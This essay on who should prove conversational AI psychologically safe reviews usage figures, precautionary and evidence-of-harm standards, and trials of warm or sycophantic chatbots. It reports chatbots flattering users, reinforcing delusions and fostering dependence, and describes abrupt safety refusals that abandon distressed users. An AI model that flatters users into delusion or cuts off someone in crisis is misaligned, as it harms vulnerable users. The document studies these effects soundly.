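# Who Bears the Burden of Proof for the Psychological Safety of Conversational AI

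## The products, the harms alleged and the question of proof

Conversational AI is software that holds conversations in ordinary language. An early example, ELIZA (1966), imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords from what a person typed and returning scripted replies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. Developers then tune the models with rewards for the replies that people prefer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Many people tell these programs about their troubles, and researchers, companies and families disagree about how doing so affects them. They also disagree about whether the company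 should have to show the effects before release, or regulators, researchers and injured users should have to show them afterwards.

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts several mental health crises linked with chatbots, including that of a father of three who became convinced that he had made a major discovery. A chatbot's flattery may have turned a passing idea into a delusion. Or an illness may already have been starting, and he would have formed a delusion around a book or an internet forum if he had had no chatbot. Or he may have been ill, and the chatbot made him worse than he would otherwise have been. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened to him without it. A company might have a few hundred such reports, and millions of users who report nothing. Nobody can yet say whether the chatbot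 is the cause, but the product must be either sold or withheld in the meantime.

If a lack of evidence counts as permission, the company, which holds the conversation records, can keep selling the chatbot and has little reason to speed up the research. If the chatbot turns out to be harmful, users' health will have suffered during the delay.

If missing evidence is grounds for prohibition, the company withdraws the chatbot, or stops it from discussing anything personal, until someone shows that it is safe. If it turns out to be harmless or helpful, people with nobody else to talk to will have lost it for nothing. Withdrawal also carries risks. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that a system that cuts off a conversation may be abandoning someone in the middle of a crisis. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) call the resulting injury "abrupt refusal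 secondary harm" and describe a user who was distressed and isolated when a safety warning followed what had felt like complete empathy. They offer the idea as a hypothesis for others to test, so it shows only that a ban could harm people too.

### Three kinds of product

General-purpose assistants are chatbots that companies sell for many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the familiar ones. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, act as a friend, partner or character in a relationship that continues from one conversation to the next. Therapy chatbots are products that developers offer for treating or managing a mental health condition; Saltz and Leibowicz name Woebot, Wysa and Noah AI. Some of the mental health products have modest aims, such as teaching breathing exercises or supporting people between counseling sessions. As of November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration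 (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) on the subject. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.)

The distinction describes what makers sell, but users pay it little attention. Emotional use, meaning use of a chatbot for comfort, companionship, or help with distress or mental illness, occurs in all three. Wei (2025), in testimony to a House subcommittee, listed advice, coaching, therapy, companionship and romantic connection among the things people seek from general-purpose chatbots not designed primarily for emotional support. People use these chatbots this way because the user chooses the topic, and the assistant will discuss nearly anything and is already on their phone. Saltz and Leibowicz describe general-purpose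 chatbots as the default "AI therapy" for many people in crisis simply because they are the most widely used.

The line between companion and therapist is also unclear. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), which examined companion chatbots as mental health support, quotes a "chatbot therapist" telling a user to "forget the professional advice for a moment". Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by William Agnew, Jared Moore and two colleagues, cites a "Licensed trauma therapist" on Character.AI and a "CounselorGPT" in ChatGPT. People can therefore find a self-described therapist on a companion platform or in a general-purpose assistant, without using a product developed by a clinical company.

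This matters for proof because the obvious demand to make of a company is that it support its own claims. A company that sells a therapy chatbot says the product helps and can be asked to prove it, but one that sells an assistant need not claim any psychological effect. Legal definitions can also fail to cover assistants. One bill in the current Congress, the Children Harmed by AI Technology Act, would define a companion chatbot by its "primary purpose" of simulating emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. That is hardly the primary purpose of ChatGPT, so a rule that used this definition would probably miss a great deal of emotional use.

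### How many people, and what the figures count

Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 sought mental health advice from a chatbot in 2025. That figure matches a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people by RAND, a research organization. Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) gives the result as 19.2% and notes that the researchers did not separate therapy chatbots from general-purpose ones. An earlier estimate by researchers at RAND, Brown and Harvard was about one in eight, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). If the two surveys' questions were comparable, the share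 grew by about half between them. In a June 2026 interview with CNN, the physician Leana Wen cited the finding that nearly two-thirds of young users had told nobody they were using chatbots for emotional support.

Adults also use language models for mental health purposes. The Stanford brief reports that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had done so, and the National Academy of Medicine, in *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, reports that 22% of adults use them for advice.

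The best recent figures from outside the United States come from Gallup, which surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Figures for companionship vary widely with the wording of the question. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from Common Sense Media, reports that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, but only about one in three had used one for social interaction or relationships. The 72% figure includes anyone who has tried a companion, so it is a poor guide to how many young people rely on one.

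Gallup also found that people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Its researchers were careful about the cause, which the survey cannot establish. Lonely people may turn to AI, AI may change their social lives, or some other circumstance may explain both (confounding). About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few could have had only chatbots for company.

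The most often quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of extreme elation, energy or irritability), 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group. Ni and Yang put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in July 2025, which would mean about 490,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and just over a million with indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

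These numbers are rough. OpenAI warns that the events are so rare that small changes in method could change the estimates substantially, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 users in a million are psychotic or manic, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people who are ill and about 1,000 who are not. The raw count would put the share at 0.16%, more than twice the true figure of 0.07%.

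Even a perfect count of distressed users would not measure the harm that the product caused. A far larger share of callers to a telephone crisis line are suicidal than of ChatGPT users, and nobody concludes that the crisis line made them suicidal. Measuring harm would require knowing how many of the same people would have been in the same state that week if they had never opened ChatGPT, and nobody has that number. OpenAI correctly observes that mental distress exists in every society, so any large body of users will include some of it, but this doesn't show that the product is harmless. Even if the rates among users exactly matched those in the general population, a chatbot might still be making some ill people worse while helping others.

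### The harms alleged and the benefits claimed

Critics, and families who have gone to court, allege roughly five kinds of harm.

- Chatbots may miss a crisis or make it worse. The Stanford researchers ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and concluded that the programs do not reliably respond appropriately to people in crisis; in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Chatterjee reports a watchdog's finding that the teenage version of ChatGPT failed to alert parents when users talked about self-harm and suicide.
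- They may reinforce delusions. GAO notes that chatbots tend to flatter users and support their point of view, and the Stanford researchers, who also read the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, found that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking.
- Users may become dependent, returning compulsively or attaching themselves to the chatbot at the expense of their obligations and well-being. The Stanford brief suggests that the chatbots' conversational tactics may be contributing to excessive use.
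- Users may withdraw from other people. Most of the companion users whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University polled expect AI to deepen isolation and loneliness in the years ahead.
- Chatbots may displace care. A person with serious depression who confides in a chatbot may put off seeing a clinician, and Wen told CNN that for such conditions a delay in treatment matters a lot.

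Defenders of chatbots mention access first. *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* (Bory, 2025) states that over one-third of Americans live in an area with an official shortage of mental health workers, and that one in four adults with mental illness reports unmet needs for treatment. A chatbot is available at any hour and has no waiting list.

Cost is another reason people use chatbots for mental health support. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) traces some of the demand to a health system that gives providers reasons not to accept insurance, which leaves many patients without options. Grando and Solomonides (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, add that people who would be ashamed to see a therapist may find a program easier to approach.

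Finally, there is relief from loneliness. Many of the companion users in the Elon poll reported comfort, confidence and motivation. More than a third also said their chatbot agrees with them too much. That tendency to agree may well cause some of the comfort as well as some of the worry, which would make it hard for a company to remove the worry without losing some of the comfort.

### Burden and standard of proof

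A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence on a question, together with the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a landlord might keep a tenant's deposit because of a scratched floor when neither of them has evidence of when it was scratched. The tenant gets the deposit back if the landlord has to prove that the tenant did it, but loses it if the tenant has to prove that the scratch was already there.

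The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. One blurry photograph might meet a low standard, while a higher one might require an inventory signed by both sides. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence, and the standard of proof determines how much they must produce. A regulator could place the burden on a chatbot company but require only a short trial with a few hundred volunteers, or place it on injured users and require so much evidence that none of them would ever win. The remark that "there is no proof that chatbots cause harm" leaves out who was supposed to look for the proof and how much would have been enough. In *Synthetic companions, real risks*, the American Institute for Boys and Men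 argues that AI companions need evidence before scale, which places the burden on those who want to expand. How much evidence they would need is a separate question.

It also matters what has to be proved. The maker of a chatbot can test before release whether it recognizes a plainly suicidal message. Finding out whether the chatbot's users fare worse over a year than they would have without it takes a long study and a comparison group. The question of whether the chatbot caused one man's delusion arises only once he is ill. There is no reason to assume that the same party should bear the burden of proof on all three questions, or that one standard would suit them all.

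The burden of proof determines who loses when there is no evidence, and therefore who has a reason to look for it. Moving the burden does not by itself produce evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that much of what is currently known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or from what the companies choose to disclose.

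## How a burden of proof works, and two ways to set it

Besides the burden and the standard of proof, any rule about proof determines what happens while evidence is missing (the default) and who decides whether the evidence is strong enough. Whoever dislikes the default usually has to produce the evidence that would change it, but a legislature can give that duty to the party the default favors. For example, it could let a company keep selling a companion chatbot while requiring the company to pay for a study of its users.

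Who decides can matter as much as the standard of proof. If a company's own safety team judges the company's evidence, even a demanding standard may not stop any releases. An agency that approves each release can require the company to do another study, while a jury that hears a case three years after a death has to decide based on the evidence the two sides present.

Legislatures can set the default in two main ways. Under a precautionary standard, the government may restrict a product or bar its release before anyone has shown harm. Under an evidence-of-harm standard, a company may sell its product freely until someone shows that it causes harm. Governments commonly use both. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of European Union policy, consumers who think a product is dangerous must usually show that it is, except with medicines, pesticides and food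 additives.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law, where damage may become irreversible before scientists understand it. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, 172 countries agreed on a weak form, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. It doesn't require anyone to act on minor threats or regardless of cost, and it doesn't shift the burden of proof. A regulator following it could require chatbots to give suicidal users a crisis line number, which costs little, without waiting for a trial to show that doing so saves lives.

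Hardly anyone objects to the weak form of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, calls the weak form a truism. He considers it useful, though, against private groups that demand unambiguous evidence of harm before accepting any regulation.

The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (January 1998), issued by a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Racine, Wisconsin, went further. It called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, and declared that the activity's proponent, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. It dropped Rio's conditions that the damage be serious or irreversible and the measures cost-effective. It also did not specify what the proponent has to prove, and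 Sunstein remarks that everything depends on that. A chatbot company might have to show that its product harms nobody, or only that it does more good than harm.

The measures can also differ. Sunstein borrows a classification from Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, that separates the weak form from three stricter ones. For chatbots, a margin of safety might mean a daily time limit set well below the level at which researchers have found problems. A best-available-technology rule might require every company to match the most reliable crisis detection on the market. A prohibition would keep a chatbot off the market until its maker showed that it posed no appreciable risk.

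The European Commission tried to turn the principle into a procedure in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as completely as they can. The principle applies only if the scientists cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure must then treat like cases alike, fit with earlier measures in similar fields, and rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

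The proportionality and review tests would matter most for chatbots. Proportionality means fitting the measure to society's chosen level of protection without aiming for zero risk, which the Commission says rarely exists. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but officials should also consider lesser ones, such as reduced exposure, provisional limits or advice to the people most at risk. Review means that measures are provisional and officials must re-examine them as the science develops. Measures have no fixed expiry date, so a restriction could last indefinitely if nobody did the research. The Commission's remedy is to let officials specify in the measure who is responsible for producing the evidence.

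The burden of proof may fall on the company. The Commission notes that approval systems for products such as drugs already reverse the burden by treating a product as dangerous until its maker shows otherwise. For other products, it would allow a reversal case by case, but not as a general rule. According to EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, most experts similarly hold that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden. Someone who invokes the principle has therefore not yet given a reason why a chatbot company should have to prove its product safe.

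### The case for waiting for evidence of harm

In an appendix on precaution published by CalEPA (2003), California's environmental protection agency, critics of the evidence-of-harm standard complain that it treats products as "innocent until proven guilty". Its defenders would accept that description. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, calls the approach "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free by default to try out new technologies, and that a government should step in beforehand only if someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He would leave other problems to lawsuits, competition, education and changing social habits once they appear.

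Thierer argues that people find out what a technology is for, and what is wrong with it, largely by using it. A committee that reviewed general-purpose assistants before release might have worried about factual errors and never thought of users who talk to them every night about a divorce. He also argues that when policy follows the worst imaginable case, the best cases never come about, and nobody can identify the people who would have benefited.

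Limited resources are another reason to ask for some evidence first. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), though guided by the precautionary principle, acknowledges that a society would exhaust its resources trying to mitigate every imaginable risk. It proposes choosing among risks by their severity, their plausibility and the availability of safeguards. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, would set a stricter condition and leave existing regulation unchanged until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In the case of a man with delusions who talks to a chatbot, this would mean comparing the chatbot with the internet forum he might have found instead.

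Waiting works well for a folding chair that collapses, because the buyer knows at once that something has gone wrong and which product caused it, and probably recovers. It works less well when the injury is slow, resembles an illness the user might have had anyway, or is fatal. Thierer's exception for serious harm doesn't entirely solve this, because somebody has to make the compelling case beforehand, and the default gives the company little reason to help.

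### How probable must harm be?

The two standards can look like a clash of temperaments, but a short calculation shows what divides them. Suppose a regulator must either restrict a chatbot or leave it alone, without knowing whether it is harmful. Let *H* be the loss from leaving a harmful product unrestricted, *B* the loss from restricting a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the product is harmful. Leaving it alone costs *H* if it is harmful and nothing if it is harmless, so the expected loss is *pH*. Restricting it costs *B* if it is harmless and nothing if it is harmful, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. The regulator does better to restrict when

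*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, and therefore

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 9, the threshold is 1/10, and the regulator should restrict once the probability of harm exceeds 10%. If *B* is 9 and *H* is 1, the threshold is 9/10. If the losses are equal, the threshold is 1/2, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in civil courts. Two officials could read the same studies, agree that the probability of harm is 30%, and still reach opposite decisions, because one is thinking of a suicidal teenager and the other of a housebound widower whose only daily conversation is with a chatbot. More research on the probability might never settle their disagreement.

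The formula also helps show who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that, before anyone has studied the chatbot, a reasonable guess for the probability of harm is 20%. If the threshold is 10%, the chatbot starts out restricted, and the company has to find evidence that lowers the probability. If the threshold is 90%, the chatbot starts out on sale, and its critics have to find evidence that raises the probability above 90%. A legislature may still assign the job of gathering evidence differently, for instance to whoever can do it most cheaply.

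The calculation treats the decision as final, but regulators can change it as they learn more. If *B* = 1, *H* = 9, the probability of harm is 30%, and each loss is spread evenly over ten years, the regulator should restrict the chatbot by the formula, at an expected loss of 0.7 (70% of 1). But if a one-year study would settle the question, and could only be done with the chatbot on sale, selling it for that year would bring a loss of 0.9 if it is harmful, or an expected loss of 0.27. The regulator would then know what to do, so this is better than restricting the chatbot forever without finding out. If researchers could do the same study with volunteers while the chatbot was off the market, the expected loss would be only 0.07. The right choice therefore depends heavily on whether anyone does the study and whether it needs millions of users.

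Regulators can also restrict part of a product. For example, an age limit or a cap on late-night use might remove two-thirds of the harm if the chatbot is harmful and sacrifice a tenth of the benefit if it is harmless. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, such a measure would be better than either a full restriction or no restriction when the probability of harm is between about 2% and 23%. Part of that range is below the 10% threshold, where the regulator would do nothing under the simple formula.

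Finally, the formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A few families may bear nearly all of *H*, while *B* consists of small losses to millions of users and the company's lost revenue. A company that did the sum itself would count the revenue in full and the harm to users mainly as a risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. It could reach a much higher threshold than a public agency would, even if everyone in the company were honest.

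### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein objects to the strong precautionary principle, which he takes to demand regulation of any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this version "leads in no direction at all", because there are risks on every side. Applied to chatbots, it would forbid selling one that might deepen a user's delusion, but also forbid withdrawing it, since that might leave another user with nobody to talk to on a bad night. It would also forbid a rule that sends every distressed user to a crisis line, because the rule might teach people to hide their distress.

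Sunstein argues that people find such an empty principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. News outlets around the world report a teenager's death after months of conversation with a chatbot, but not a death that a chatbot prevented, which often nobody could know about.

Noah Sachs, another law professor, defends strong precaution in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He restricts it to serious threats and treats it as a presumption in favor of regulation, which the proponent can overcome by showing that the risk is acceptable. The regulation could be a ban, a limit on use or a required warning. The principle also allows costs and benefits to be weighed, since a law can require the proponent to prove that the benefits are greater.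 Sachs points out that the United States already approves new drugs this way, and that system is clearly able to reach decisions. The philosopher Ahteensuu (2007) likewise concludes that the charges of incoherence, vagueness and adverse effects defeat only implausible readings of the principle.

Sachs's version avoids the paralysis because a rule about who must bring evidence doesn't contradict itself. But it does so by letting regulators weigh the trade-offs Sunstein wanted them to consider, and once a company can win by proving net benefit, the principle no longer determines the result.

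The default also has the drawback Sunstein pointed out. Holding back an unreleased product during testing deprives people only of something they never had. But hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, so a hold would take the product away from them, which carries its own risk of harm. A milder default, such as provisionally limiting some features while the company gathers evidence, would reduce that risk.

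### Why the evidence threshold is partly a value judgment

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. If he is right, they can't leave all the value judgments to politicians when they decide whether chatbots cause harm. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with a claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The drug claim needs much better evidence because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

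Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability, such as 30%, and let the regulator apply a threshold. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that the judgments begin earlier, while scientists are still producing the data. In her main example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about which showed cancer. Researchers who read chat transcripts face a similar problem when they decide whether a chatbot that calls a user's theory "fascinating" is encouraging a delusion. Counting such borderline replies will raise more false alarms, while leaving them out will miss more real cases.

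Douglas holds that values may properly influence how much evidence is enough, but may not replace it. Still, whoever designs a study makes some of these choices, and a company that studies its own chatbot will make them unless someone else sets the definitions beforehand. The Commission calls deciding the acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility", and the details of the research are part of that decision.

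### Should the company carry the burden?

The best argument for placing the burden on companies is that they have the evidence, or could get it. A company holds the conversation records and can give half its users a less flattering version of the chatbot to see whether they fare better. An outside researcher needs the company's help to get those records or run that experiment. Under an evidence-of-harm standard, the company also has a reason not to look for harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help an opposing lawyer. If the company had to prove safety, a lack of evidence would count against it instead of against the plaintiff.

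Companies also choose the design. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) argue in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists* that makers deliberately build chatbots to mimic empathy and be constantly available, and that expecting users to resist is neither fair nor effective. Companies also take the profit, and if somebody else pays for the injuries, companies will spend too little on preventing them. Sachs adds a moral version of the argument, that people who impose a risk on others for gain owe it to them to investigate the risk and justify it.

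The obvious argument on the other side is cost. Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind the therapy chatbot Woebot, describes that cost from experience in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*. The company had a safety committee with a paid outside physician as chair, a doctoral-level head of safety monitoring, a lead biostatistician and staff to document every event. More than 1.5 million people used Woebot, and the company detected no serious adverse events. Darcy supports such monitoring but warns that when doing the right thing is prohibitively expensive and slow, people may be tempted to operate as if no regulation applied to them. Darcy has an interest in lighter rules, but the warning is plausible, especially if a company can avoid the burden by not calling its chatbot therapy.

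Heavy requirements also favor large firms. A $10 million study costs ten dollars a user for a company with a million users, and one cent a user for a company with a billion. Requirements that grow with the number of users would help, as would studies that several small companies could share.

DeSmog's *Once And For All* (2011) disputes the journalist Ronald Bailey's objection that precaution "demands the impossible", because researchers can never show that a technology will never do significant harm. Bailey is right that researchers can't show this, so no company could meet a rule that demands proof of zero risk. Both the Commission and Sachs reject such rules. A regulator could instead require a company to show that its users do no worse than a comparison group, within a margin the regulator sets in advance.

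Daniel Barron, another contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, argues that safety always relates to a specific task, and that regulators should judge an AI tool by the job it does and the consequences of failure. This is harder to do for a general-purpose assistant than for an appointment scheduler, which has one job, because users can give an assistant any task they think of and a company can't run a trial for each.

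Together, these arguments support requiring companies to produce evidence more strongly than they support banning a chatbot until the evidence arrives. That a company holds the records is an excellent reason to make it study or share them. But it has no bearing on whether the chatbot should stay on sale in the meantime, which depends on the probability of harm and the two losses. The company also shouldn't be the only judge of the evidence it produces. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, warns in its discussion of losing control of AI that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. The same incentives apply to evidence about how chatbots affect users' minds.

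### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

People who work on AI policy have had much the same argument about AI in general. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that early precautions rest on thin evidence and are therefore more likely to backfire, but rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It would postpone work on risks that depend on capabilities not yet in sight. The risks of emotional use don't fall into that category, because people already use chatbots in this way.

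Both politicians and researchers have called for more evidence. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that policymakers should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policy. This position leaves room for lighter measures when the evidence is weaker.

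Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies disclose selectively and researchers study what is easy to measure, so evidence may be missing because people haven't looked for it. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't make the argument for more research wrong.

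Their more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. For chatbots, a ban on romantic role-play with minors would be substantive, and a duty to report suicides linked with the product would be a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including requirements for risk assessments by independent third parties, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and regular reports on a system's effects after release. Of the seven jurisdictions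 they compared in February 2025, only the European Union required regular reports on effects after release.

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani's group also called for evaluation, monitoring and incident reporting. They complain mainly that the group gave regulators no particular role in this work. Although Sunstein is hostile to strong precaution, he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

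They disagree more about how burdensome the rules are. Casper and colleagues consider most process rules a light burden, and point out that the largest developers have already promised to meet even the heavier requirements, such as risk assessments. Darcy's account of Woebot suggests that thorough monitoring is expensive for a small company, although Woebot was preparing for regulation as a medical device, which demands far more than registration or an annual report. Companies also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. It may well, but only if a legislature or court concludes from it that something is wrong.

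## What studies show about harm and benefit

A fair amount of evidence now exists on how likely chatbots are to harm their users, but most of it concerns mild effects over a few weeks. The best evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign people to treatments by chance. The groups then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference is probably due to the treatment. In surveys and follow-up studies, people choose how much to talk to a chatbot, so heavy and light users may already differ in ways that affect the results. Case reports have no comparison group.

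Trials measure loneliness and mood with questionnaires that use different scales, so researchers usually convert the results to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. By convention, 0.2 SD counts as a small difference and 0.8 SD as a large one. A treatment that lowers loneliness by 0.1 SD would leave the typical treated person less lonely than about 54% of untreated people, instead of 50%.

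### Going without a chatbot

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came close to comparing chatbot use with no use. They paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for a single day. A browser extension blocked the services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD). Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or wider psychological well-being.

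Hardly any of this use was emotional. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. An assistant may therefore make people a little lonelier by removing small reasons to talk to each other. If so, a chatbot could respond perfectly to every distressed user and still have this effect on everyone else.

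The result is tentative. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may want to believe it did them good. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

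### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Most other trials compare one kind of chatbot with another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being was no different. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

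The researchers preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result needs to be replicated. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best or was easiest to talk to. High user ratings therefore wouldn't prove that a company's chatbot is psychologically safe, because ratings can rise while users' satisfaction with other people falls.

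Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They asked 2,028 British adults, a sample that matched the census, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same model with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. The versions' behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants were randomly assigned a version and a topic, either their own lives or British politics.

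In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions also showed more attachment, reporting about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. That sadness grew over the month in every group, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and it grew faster with the warm versions.

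Mental health hardly differed between the warm and cold groups. The difference on a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This interval is narrow enough to suggest that a month with a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one is unlikely to change the average adult's emotional health by more than 0.05 standard deviations. A few people could still have got much worse without noticeably changing the average.

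People who talked about their own lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial who had only one conversation. The political group had better emotional health than these people, while the personal group had about the same. This suggests that the personal group missed a benefit more than it was harmed, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random.

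The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. About 23% of participants fit this pattern. The researchers estimated that one additional person would fit it for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics. They based these figures on trends in questionnaire answers and did not diagnose anyone with an addiction.

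*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. The first version of the paper reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but a revised abstract reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions.

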